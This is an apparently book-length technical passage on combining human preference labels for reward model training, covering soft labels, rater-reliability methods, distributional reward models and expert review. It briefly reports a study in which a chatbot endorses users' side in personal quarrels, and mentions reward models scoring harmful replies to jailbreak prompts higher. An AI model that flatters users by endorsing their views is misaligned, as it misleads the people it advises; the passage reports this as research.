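A majority vote records a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split as the same label. A soft label keeps the difference. If a share s of the raters chose A, the training loss becomes:

loss = −s × log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − s) × log P(B preferred to A)

This is the average loss over the individual votes, so training on each vote separately gives the same result if every pair has the same number of votes.

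Majority labels change what the reward model predicts. If 70% of people prefer A, the majority of a five-person panel prefers it 84% of the time, and a model trained on the majority labels learns to predict 84% instead of 70%.

| Share of people who prefer A | Score gap from soft labels | Share of five-person majorities for A | Score gap from majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 68% | 0.77 |
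| 70% | 0.85 | 84% | 1.64 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 99% | 4.75 |

Voting roughly doubles the gap. This is reasonable for a factual question, because five independent judges together know more than one judge does, but it is a mistake if the score should show how many people prefer an answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models both ways on MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. On pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer an average 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for the model trained on every vote. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. Training on every vote therefore cut the score gaps by about half, broadly in line with the table.

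However, neither kind of training taught the models to recognise contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that the gaps were about as wide when raters disagreed as when they agreed. A soft label records the disagreement over one pair, but the reward model still has to predict from the text of a new pair whether people will disagree about it.

### Weighting raters by accuracy

A majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. If the developer knew how accurate each rater was, probability theory would supply better weights. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better answer before anyone votes. A vote for A from a rater who is right 90% of the time makes A nine times as likely as B to be better. A vote from a rater who is right 60% of the time makes it only 1.5 times as likely. The odds from independent raters multiply, so their logarithms add up:

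weight of a vote = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A rater with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20, and one with 60% accuracy has a weight of 0.41. Five raters with 60% accuracy have a combined weight of 2.03, so the 90% rater narrowly outweighs them. When all five disagree with her, she is right 54% of the time. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. A rater who is right only 40% of the time has a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other answer.

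### Dawid and Skene's method

Developers rarely know their raters' accuracy, since measuring it requires the true labels, and finding those is the purpose of the exercise. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate both from the votes alone:

1. Guess the true label of each pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing their votes with the guesses.
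3. Re-estimate the labels, weighting each vote by the rater's accuracy. Each label is now a probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In this invented example, three raters judge the same 100 pairs:

| Votes | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 45 |
| Rater 1 disagrees with the other two | 13 |
| Rater 2 disagrees with the other two | 21 |
| Rater 3 disagrees with the other two | 21 |

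Rater 1 sides with the majority on 45 + 21 + 21 = 87 pairs, and raters 2 and 3 on 79 each. The weights are therefore 1.90, 1.32 and 1.32. On the 13 pairs where rater 1 stands alone, the other two have a combined weight of 2.65, which is 0.75 more than rater 1's. Rater 1 therefore has a 32% chance of being right on each of those pairs, compared with zero under the majority vote. Where rater 2 or rater 3 stands alone, the majority has an 87% chance of being right, and where all three agree, the chance is 99%.

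The next round uses these probabilities to count each rater's correct votes. Rater 1 gets 45 × 0.99 + 13 × 0.32 + 42 × 0.87, or about 85, and raters 2 and 3 get about 74 each. The gap between rater 1 and the other two has widened from 8 points to 11. Majority voting had overstated the accuracy of the weaker two, because each rater's own vote helps to decide the majority.

The counts match what we would expect from independent raters with true accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, and further rounds converge on these figures. In the seventh round, the estimates begin to favor rater 1 on the 13 pairs where she disagrees with both other raters, and her estimated chance of being right on those pairs converges to 62%. The final labels are right on about 90% of all pairs, which is only a small improvement because the majority vote was already right on 87%.

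The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true label. This matters when raters can declare a tie, since one rater may label half of all clear wins as ties while another never declares a tie. The method needs many votes from each rater, and it assumes that every pair has one true label and that raters' mistakes are independent.

Real raters' mistakes rarely follow such a simple pattern. In *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021) tested later variants of the method on labels for photographs. The methods looked better than they were when simulated raters confused all pairs of categories equally often. Liao and colleagues measured the errors of 67 crowdworkers and found that people confuse particular categories with each other. In simulations based on those errors, the methods needed far more labels.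 Preference data may have the same problem, since raters who all favor long answers make mistakes on the same pairs.

### Reliability inside the reward model

Dawid and Skene's method compares raters who judged the same pair, but typical preference data has only one rater per pair. Developers can instead compare each rater's choices with the reward model's predictions. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, describe two ways to add a rater's reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. Here P is the usual probability that a rater prefers A:

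chance that this rater chooses A = q × P + (1 − q) × (1 − P)

chance that this rater chooses A = 1 / (1 + e^(−trust × Δ))

In the upper formula, the rater reports the opposite of the predicted preference with probability 1 − q, however obvious the choice. This suits someone who sometimes clicks the wrong button. In the lower formula, trust multiplies the score gap, which suits someone who can't see subtle differences but gets the obvious cases right. With q at 0.9 and trust at 0.71, both formulas predict that the rater will choose the better answer 80% of the time when the gap is 2. At a gap of 5, the upper formula predicts 89% and the lower one 97%.

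#### Negative trust

Hosseini and colleagues use the lower formula and let trust fall below zero. Training raises the trust placed in a rater when their choices match the current scores and lowers it when they don't. A rater who chooses at random ends up with trust near zero. One who consistently picks the worse answer ends up with negative trust, so the method reverses their choices and learns from them.

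The formula can't be used to tell which raters are reliable, because reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged. The method therefore starts with equal trust in every rater and all scores at zero, which makes the first training step a plain vote on which direction is "better". In simulations, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs when three raters were reliable and one was reversed, but the wrong direction every time when one was reliable and three were reversed.

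The researchers also used the ratings to train simulated robots. When one of four raters reversed every preference, the robots succeeded at a sweeping task about 85% of the time. They succeeded about half as often with the best rival method, and almost never with a method that weighted all the raters equally. All the raters were computer programs with fixed behaviour, and no experiment involved language.

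Negative trust is riskier with people. It could recover useful information from a contractor who deliberately picks the worse answer. But a careful rater who likes short answers can produce the same pattern of disagreement if the other raters like long ones, and the method would then count her votes for shorter answers as votes for longer ones.

#### Tests on real preferences

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to real raters' choices. They estimated how often each rater chose A, B or a tie for each true label, removed pairs the method classed as ties, and gave the remaining pairs more weight when reliable raters agreed. With equally reliable raters, a pair with a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and one with a 3–2 split gets 0.51.

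They then trained language models by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the Llama-3-8B models trained on MultiPref beat a fixed rival on two automatic benchmarks. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| Treatment of the labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
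| Majority vote, without the pairs raters were least confident about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weights for agreement only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Dawid-Skene labels and weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Dawid-Skene labels helped, but on Arena-Hard they did hardly better than dropping the pairs that raters had marked as uncertain. They may work partly because they also remove contested pairs. The method classed 29% of the pairs as ties and dropped them, against 12% for majority vote. The gains also varied, and with a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B, the full method lowered DPO's Arena-Hard result from 78.2% to 77.1%.

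Huang and colleagues could identify MultiPref's 227 raters, but not the raters in *HelpSteer2*. For *HelpSteer2*, they treated each position in the list of ratings as one person, so six imaginary raters represented hundreds of real ones. The method still improved most results. The positions differed in their scoring patterns, but this could be because the project called in extra raters mainly for difficult answers. The improvement on *HelpSteer2* is therefore weak evidence that the method identified unreliable people.

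#### Reliability of single judgements

Some methods estimate whether individual labels are correct. *RE-PO* (2025) also estimates rater reliability. It alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and training the policy with labels weighted by that probability. Hosseini and colleagues describe *Reliability-Aware Preference Learning* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2025) as weighting each judgement by its estimated reliability when training the reward model.

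Such methods have little evidence for identifying reversed labels when each pair has only one label. Suppose 10% of labels are reversed. If a model correctly predicts that 95% of honest raters would prefer one response, a label favouring the other has a 68% chance of being reversed. If the correct prediction is 70%, the chance is only 21%, because 30% of honest raters would have made that choice anyway. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove more generally, in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, that no method can find all the reversed labels from one judgement per pair unless the true score gaps are very wide.

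Their own method leaves most labels at full weight, reduces the weight of those that the model contradicts, and reverses the most extreme cases. They tested it by reversing 10% to 30% of the labels in a preference dataset. The trained model's win rate didn't fall as the share of reversed labels grew, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO on the original labels. Undoing the artificial reversals can't explain that advantage, because the original labels had none. The method may have corrected real mistakes or suppressed genuine disagreement.

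### Correcting each rater's use of the scale

*PEBS* deals with a different problem, the lenient and strict raters who use a numerical scale differently. It assumes that a rater's score is a straight-line function of the reward model's score:

rater's score = slope × reward + offset

The slope shows how far the rater spreads out the scores, and the offset shows how generous they are. With only a few ratings, both estimates are unreliable, so the method moves them towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets this weight:

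weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + variance of this rater's estimate)

Suppose offsets vary between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one rater's scores vary around the straight line with a standard deviation of 25 points. This rater's first five scores average 20 points above the prediction for a typical rater. The variance between raters is 100 and the variance of the estimate is 625/5 = 125, so the weight is 100/(100 + 125) = 0.44 and the method subtracts about 9 points from the rater's scores. If the average is still 20 points too high after 50 scores, the weight rises to 0.89 and the correction to about 18 points.

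In a test on 1,394 real raters from PRISM, who scored answers out of 100, this method reduced the typical error in predicting a rater's scores from 25.5 points to 23.3 (8.6%). Separate estimates for each rater, without the averaging, reduced it by 7.0%. Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, and it helped even when the researcher shuffled the reward model's scores at random, so most of the gain came from identifying which raters give high marks.

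The correction made predictions worse for 28% of the raters. Averaging pulls the estimates for unusual raters towards the norm, especially when they have given few ratings, and *PEBS* recommends a separate check on minority raters where their views matter. The correction did more harm than good with about three ratings per person and became worthwhile at five. On MultiPref, where raters compared answers instead of scoring them out of 100, the gain was only 0.5%. The method is therefore useful for pooling numerical scores, but helps little when a developer collects only comparisons.

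### When the majority is wrong

Methods that infer reliability from agreement can give too little weight to the raters who are right. Suppose two physicists and three ordinary raters who share several misconceptions judge answers about science. Because the ordinary raters usually form the majority, the method might estimate their accuracy at 95% each and the physicists' at 80%. When the physicists reject a popular mistake, their two votes have a combined weight of 2.77, against 8.83 for the other three. The method then gives the wrong answer a 99.8% chance of being right. A soft label would have recorded the 3–2 split.

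More rounds of estimation don't help, because each one starts from labels that the raters' shared misconceptions have already shaped. Expert labels on some of the pairs can give the estimates a basis other than agreement among the raters.

The assumption of a true label fails altogether on questions of value. Huang and colleagues say their "true preference" is a statistical summary and needn't be objectively correct. But the calculation still treats a rater who disagrees with that summary as less reliable, and gives their opinion less weight on every other pair. Coyne advises against using agreement as a test when ratings should represent a community, and that advice applies to these weights too.

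### What votes don't record

Even honest and careful votes can hide a serious conflict. In this example, raters value two answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the same number means the same benefit to everyone:

| Answer | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 40% of raters | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |

A wins the vote by 60 to 40, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.41 higher than B. But B's average value is nearly twice A's, because the majority loses very little if the policy chooses B, while the minority loses everything if it chooses A.

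*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises on university applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for low-income students. The developer trains the chatbot on its users' preferences, and it stops mentioning the grant to students who can't afford university without it.

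More votes wouldn't help. Suppose instead that the 60% valued A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, and the 40% valued A at 0.4 and B at 0.5. The vote would still be 60 to 40, but A would now have the higher average, 0.70 against 0.26. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from choices alone, even with unlimited data. The developer needs some measure of how much people care, and has to decide whether one person's strong preference should outweigh several people's mild ones, though a rule that favors the most intense preferences has its own dangers.

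#### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when raters differ, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of votes it wins against each of the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the model can give each answer any score.

The Borda count can put an answer first even though most people prefer another. Add an answer C to the example, which the 60% value at 0 and the 40% value at 0.5:

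| Answer | Votes won against A | Votes won against B | Votes won against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although 60% of people still prefer A to B. The best-fitting scores put B 0.31 ahead of A and so predict that 58% prefer B. Nobody changed their mind about A or B, but the comparisons with C changed the scores of both.

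This also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda count for B would drop to 40%, and A would win.

Most training sets have only two answers per prompt, and with two answers the Borda count and the majority vote agree. The theorem therefore doesn't describe real reward models exactly. But a reward model combines evidence from similar answers, so votes about one pair can still distort its scores for another pair.

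#### Why raters disagree

The harm from hiding conflicts depends on how many disagreements are genuine. Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred different answers, with at least one preference more than slight, in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters on both sides called their choice significantly better in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one cause, and the table leaves out the rarest ones.

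| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Error in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes. The table supports a weaker claim, because the researchers inferred the raters' reasons without asking them. It shows how the answers differed, but it can't distinguish a wish for detail from a bias towards length. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of nearly 0.6.

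Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreement is mostly random error. They also add to the earlier evidence on length by raising the possibility that raters favor longer answers slightly on average, while individuals strongly prefer either longer or shorter ones. If so, a correction based on the average would suit few raters.

### Distributional reward models

Some researchers have responded by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions. One predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and the other gives a probability to each of several possible scores. In the version with a mean and a standard deviation, the chance that a rater prefers A is:

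Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. A wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50%, so the model can give an answer a high average score and still show that people disagree about it.

They tested the idea on Anthropic's early data, in which raters judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The reward models weren't told which was which. They then showed the models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of cases. The version with several possible scores did so in 32% of cases when the researchers compared average scores, but in only 13% when they scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its range. With that second method, accuracy on ordinary helpfulness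 comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

The test shows that the range contains useful information about a conflict between two instructions. It is weaker evidence about conflicts between people, and the researchers didn't train a policy on the new scores. Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from raters who disagree. Their own distributional models were better than standard ones at telling pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

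Developers can respond to a warning of this kind by inspecting the contested pairs, treating the result of an automatic test as undecided, or training the policy to ask what the user meant when a request is ambiguous. Scoring by the bottom of the range is more drastic. It suits dangerous instructions, where one serious objection may be enough to reject an answer, but on matters of taste it would let a few people veto an answer they dislike.

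A distributional model also can't show what causes the spread it predicts, which could be carelessness or a moral conflict. The same proof applies to it as to any other method that learns from choices, so its estimates of how much people care depend partly on the shape of the distribution that the developer assumed.

### Separate scores for different groups

A group-specific reward model scores each answer separately for each group of people. In the example of A and B, it would score A higher for the 60% and B higher for the 40%, and a policy with access to each user's group could give everyone the answer they prefer. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the main motive for personalised and group-aware models is evidence that preferences vary between people and contexts.

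Such a model needs much more data. With 10,000 independent judgements, the margin of error on a preference share is about 1 percentage point. If the developer divides them equally among 20 groups, the margin for each group is more than 4 points. A model can reduce this margin by sharing information between groups, but that moves the estimates for small groups towards the average, as *PEBS* does with raters who have given few scores.

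The developer also has to find groups whose members want similar things, and demographic categories may be poor substitutes for such groups. *PEBS* examined six traits, including age, education and politics. Only gender had a clear effect on how raters used the scale, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in their offsets. This result concerns how generously raters score rather than what they value, but it is a reason to test a grouping before relying on it.

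To use the right group's scores, the university chatbot would have to ask students about their family's income, which some would rather not reveal, or guess it from their writing and sometimes be wrong. In this case, adding one sentence about the grant to every answer would barely inconvenience the majority. A developer can find such compromises only by keeping the individual votes and some record of how much the answer mattered to each person.

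## Using expert review to correct ordinary raters

When most raters share a misconception, developers can correct it by giving expert raters the final decision on some questions. Neither a majority vote nor weights based on agreement can correct it. Because experts are scarce and expensive, developers have to choose carefully which questions the experts decide and which pairs they see.

### Where an expert should overrule other raters

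An expert's judgement should count for more when the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking and takes training to recognise. Examples are whether two medicines are safe to take together, whether a landlord's letter gives enough notice, and whether a program exposes a password. An ordinary rater can tell whether the letter reads well, but not whether a court would reject it. Automatic tests of code are cheaper than a programmer's time, so programmers are most useful for checking what the tests miss. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues asked programmers to check that code had enough comments and followed established style.

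Experts have no special authority over tone, or over whether an answer is useful to a lay reader. A cardiologist may find the word "palpitations" clear because she has used it for twenty years, but a patient who has to look it up is a better judge of the answer's clarity.

Many answers raise both kinds of question, so it helps to ask the expert something narrow. A doctor asked which answer is better may choose the one with more caveats because doctors write that way. The developer can instead ask her whether either answer contains an error that could hurt someone, use her verdict to remove the dangerous answers, and let ordinary raters choose among the rest.

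### Three ways to use experts' time

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs in a specialist field. An ordinary judgement costs $1 and an expert one $10, roughly the low and high ends of Lambert's price range for human feedback. Experts can label every pair, label only the pairs on which three ordinary raters disagree, or label a random sample that the developer uses to correct the rest. The table uses an assumed dispute rate of 24%, the share of *HelpSteer2* pairs on which Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences.

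| Arrangement | Ordinary judgements | Expert judgements | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts label everything | 0 | 10,000 | $100,000 |
| Experts settle disputes | 30,000 | 2,400 | $54,000 |
| Experts label a random sample of 400 extra pairs | 10,400 | 400 | $14,400 |

The simplest arrangement is to have experts label everything, as Wang and colleagues did for science and programming. They used at least three specialists for each of 13,775 pairs, which required more than 41,000 judgements. Having experts settle only the disputes costs less, but the saving depends on how often raters disagree. At MultiPref's disagreement rate of 39%, the cost would rise to $69,000. Having experts review a random sample is by far the cheapest option, but it corrects averages and leaves almost every individual label unchanged.

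Sending disputes to a senior judge is common even among experts. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared each of three senior physicians with the other two, using the verdict of those two when they agreed and a fourth physician's when they didn't.

#### Errors on which everyone agrees

A serious flaw in this arrangement is that if all the ordinary raters make the same mistake, there is no dispute and no expert sees the pair. The table shows what happens when three raters judge each pair independently and an expert sees only the pairs on which they split.

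| Share of ordinary raters who prefer the wrong answer | All three choose the right answer | They split, and an expert decides | All three choose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| 50% | 13% | 75% | 13% |
| 70% | 3% | 63% | 34% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 27% | 73% |

When experts review only the answers that ordinary raters disagree on, a misconception shared by more than half of those raters becomes less likely to reach an expert as it spreads. Adding ordinary raters helps when only half of such raters hold the misconception, because a larger panel is more likely to disagree. It helps much less when nearly all of them hold it, and not at all when they all do. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the factual errors in confident answers, so they could easily have agreed that a confident answer with errors was correct.

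Developers can also send high-stakes pairs, such as any in which an answer mentions a drug dose, to experts even when the raters agree. This catches unanimous mistakes about doses, but not about subjects the developers didn't select for review.

A better safeguard is to have experts also check a random sample of the undisputed pairs. Checking 150 of the 7,600 undisputed pairs in the example would cost another $1,500. If the experts reversed 12 of the 150, the developer could estimate that about 600 of the undisputed labels were wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 300 to 900. The developer could then decide whether to pay for more expert labels.

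### Expert and ordinary labels on the same material

MultiPref is one of the few public datasets that allow a direct comparison between crowdworkers and experts. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs, and the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. On another 14%, only one group declared a tie.

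The 9.2% comes to about 265 pairs, or 2.5% of the whole dataset. An expert who reviewed only the pairs the crowdworkers disagreed on would have seen none of these.

However, some of these reversals would occur even if experts and crowdworkers had identical opinions. Suppose 80% of each group prefers answer A and nobody declares a tie. By chance, both crowdworkers will sometimes pick one answer while both experts pick the other. This would happen in 11% of the cases in which both groups are unanimous. Comparing two crowdworkers with two others would be a useful check, but MultiPref has only two crowdworkers per pair. The 9.2% is therefore how often a new panel changes the verdict, which is different from how often ordinary raters are wrong.

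Both groups also ranked the six language models in the dataset in the same order, although the models' win rates shifted by up to 2.8 percentage points. Jha suspects that the choice of raters matters more in reward model training, which uses individual labels, but didn't test this. A reward model also pools evidence from many pairs, so reversals would partly cancel out there too if their directions were random, but not if they consistently favored one kind of answer.

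The gap is clearer when raters look for something specific. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Raters then looked for replies that endorsed the writer's view of events, for example by agreeing about who was to blame for a quarrel.

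When two clinically trained raters both found an endorsement, a majority of lay raters noticed it only 60% of the time. For replies without an endorsement, the majority was correct 86% of the time. Lay raters also rated the friend and the therapist as similarly helpful, although the friend endorsed the writer's view more often and offered fewer alternative interpretations. If developers asked these raters only which reply was more helpful, a reward model would learn little about endorsement.

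Here the clinicians were better at noticing what a reply did. Chi and colleagues argue that endorsement could plausibly make a conflict worse, but the ratings don't measure what happened to anyone afterwards. A user who only wants sympathy may reasonably prefer the friend.

#### Specialists in *HelpSteer3-Preference*

The largest public set of specialist preferences provides less evidence about the value of expertise than its size suggests, because only specialists judged the science and programming pairs. Wang and colleagues' weighted kappa, calculated after filtering, was 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code, almost the same as for general questions, but nobody knows how ordinary raters would have judged the specialist pairs.

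Reward models trained on the whole dataset scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a model picks the better answer. Wang and colleagues report an improvement of about 10 percentage points over earlier reward models. But the dataset was also more than four times as large as *HelpSteer2-Preference* and had newer, more varied prompts, so the specialists may account for only part of the improvement.

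A direct test would be to train one reward model on expert labels and another on ordinary labels for the same pairs, then compare both on new pairs judged by other experts. MultiPref has the labels for such a test, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Where experts disagree with each other

Developers should check whether experts agree with each other before letting them overrule ordinary raters. On MultiPref, the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie versus a win as a difference.

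The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of chatbots' answers about health. Borgohain and Mariathas's *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who decided whether a reply met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. They disagreed most often over whether a reply should have asked for more information (30%), and nearly as often over emergency referrals (26%).

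The physicians agreed about 78% of the time, but they passed 77% of the replies, so they would often have agreed by chance. A rough calculation gives a kappa of just under 0.4. HealthBench reported agreement of only 55% to 75%, presumably because it used a different calculation.

Hiring different physicians would probably not reduce disagreement much. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance.

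Adding context to prompts might reduce disagreement among physicians a little. When a prompt was ambiguous or left out necessary information, the odds that physicians would disagree were 2.55 times as high as for a clear prompt. Real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. This is encouraging, because a developer can add a patient's age or medical history to a test prompt but can't remove uncertainty from medicine. However, missing information and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even with perfect prompts.

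#### Three psychiatrists

Agreement was much worse in Jafari, Rust and colleagues' *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Three certified psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health, using the same instructions and eight scales for safety and quality. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as a minimum. This measure is 1 when every difference in the scores comes from the replies and close to 0 when the raters' scores have little in common. On one scale, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means the psychiatrists disagreed more than chance would predict.

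The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage, and least about ADHD. Some consistently scored higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so the differences weren't random. In interviews, one put safety first, another wanted to keep the person talking, and a third stressed cultural background.

Averaging the psychiatrists' scores would be a poor way to settle their disagreement. If one gives 5 to a reply that immediately urges the user to call a crisis line, and another gives it 1 because the user may stop talking, the average is 3, the score for a mediocre reply, though neither thinks the reply is mediocre. Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving such disagreements. But a developer still has to train one policy, and should choose an approach openly and ask experts to apply it, rather than let the approach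 depend on which three psychiatrists were chosen. Three people can show that experts sometimes disagree this much, but not how often they do.

Other mental health experts have agreed far more often. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), two experts agreed on 87% of 200 preference pairs from a counselling dataset. The task probably explains much of the difference. The experts only had to choose the better of two replies, so a strict expert and a lenient one could make the same choice.

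### Correcting an average with a random sample

When experts provide a suitable standard, a small random sample of their judgements can correct a much larger set of ordinary ones. Statisticians developed this method, called prediction-powered inference, to combine a few trusted measurements with many predictions, usually from a machine-learning model. The calculation is the same when ordinary raters' judgements take the place of the predictions.

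Suppose ordinary raters prefer the more confident answer in 62% of 10,000 pairs. Both groups then judge another 400 pairs, drawn at random from the same source. Ordinary raters prefer the more confident answer in 61% of these, and experts in 48%. The difference on the shared pairs is an estimate of the ordinary raters' bias, and the developer applies it to the large set:

corrected share = 62% + (48% − 61%) = 49%

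To find the margin of error, the developer needs to know how often the two groups differ. Suppose they differ on 100 of the 400 pairs. Ordinary raters must have chosen the confident answer on 76 of these and experts on 24, since 76 − 24 = 52, which is 13% of 400. The uncertainty comes from both samples:

variance = (0.25 − 0.13²) / 400 + (0.62 × 0.38) / 10,000 = 0.000606

margin of error = 1.96 × √0.000606 = 4.8 percentage points

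The corrected share is therefore between about 44% and 54%. The experts may slightly favor either kind of answer, but they clearly don't share the ordinary raters' preference for confidence.

The experts' 400 judgements alone would have given 48%, with a margin of 4.9 points, so the 10,000 ordinary judgements hardly improved the estimate. They can contribute more if the developer gives them less weight:

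corrected share = expert share + weight × (ordinary share in the large set − ordinary share in the sample)

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, however biased the cheap judgements are, and that with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as an estimate from the trusted judgements alone. Here the best weight is about a half.

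| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary raters only | 62% | ±1.0 points |
| Experts only | 48% | ±4.9 points |
| Corrected, full weight | 49% | ±4.8 points |
| Corrected, half weight | 48.5% | ±4.2 points |

Using ordinary raters alone gives the most precise estimate, but also the one furthest from the experts' view. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), treating predicted labels as real observations leads to false positives. The paper provides formulas for calculating in advance how many trusted labels a study needs. In this example, the developer would need about 1,850 expert judgements for a margin of 2 points, compared with 2,400 if they ignored the ordinary raters. They would need even fewer than 1,850 if the two groups agreed more often.

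#### What the correction assumes

The correction works only if the 400 pairs represent the rest. If the developer sends the experts only disputed pairs, the raters' bias on those pairs may be larger or smaller than on the undisputed ones, and applying the resulting correction to all 10,000 could make the estimate worse. Experts can still judge a larger share of the disputed pairs if they see some of every kind and the developer weights the results to account for the difference. If they judge one in ten disputed pairs and one in fifty undisputed ones, each disputed pair they judge should count as 10 and each undisputed pair as 50.

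The correction also assumes that the experts are right, and the margin of error doesn't account for their mistakes. If another panel had preferred the confident answer in 55% of the 400 pairs, the corrected share would have been 56% instead of 49%. Having two experts independently judge some of the sample will show how much the result depends on the choice of expert, but it won't reveal a mistake that their whole profession makes.

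The same sample can also be used to grade individual raters. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) proposed scoring each rater from −1 to 1 by how often they matched an expert on a representative set of items, and weighting their other labels by that score. Like other expert checks on individual raters, this requires each rater to label many of the same items as the expert.

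### Training a reward model on both kinds of label

The developer knows that the true share is 49%, but not which of the 10,000 labels to change. To train a reward model, the developer can instead correct the gradient, the direction in which each training step adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. Wrong labels skew the gradient, and the developer can estimate by how much from the pairs that both ordinary raters and experts have labeled.

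Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, combine three gradients. The method was designed for scarce human labels and plentiful AI labels, but it can be written for experts and ordinary raters:

update = a × (expert labels on the sample) + b × (ordinary labels on the large set) + (1 − a − b) × (ordinary labels on the sample)

With a and b both equal to 1, this is the full-weight correction from the previous example, applied to gradients. With a at 1 and b at 0, training uses only the expert labels, and with a at 0 and b at 1 it uses only the ordinary labels on the large set. Earlier methods kept a at 1, which removes the bias but leaves the result dependent on a small and noisy expert sample. Frankel and colleagues let a fall below 1, accepting some bias in exchange for less noise. When the large set is very large, the best value is:

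a = bias² / (bias² + S / n)

Here n is the number of expert-labelled pairs, and S is the variance in the expert gradients that the ordinary labels can't predict. In the confidence example, S is about 0.18 and n is 400. With a bias of 13 percentage points, the formula gives a = 0.97, so the developer should correct almost fully. If the bias were only 2 points and S stayed the same, a would be 0.47, because the expert sample would be too noisy to justify a full correction. In real training nobody knows the bias, so the method estimates the required quantities from the trusted labels and adjusts a and b as training proceeds.

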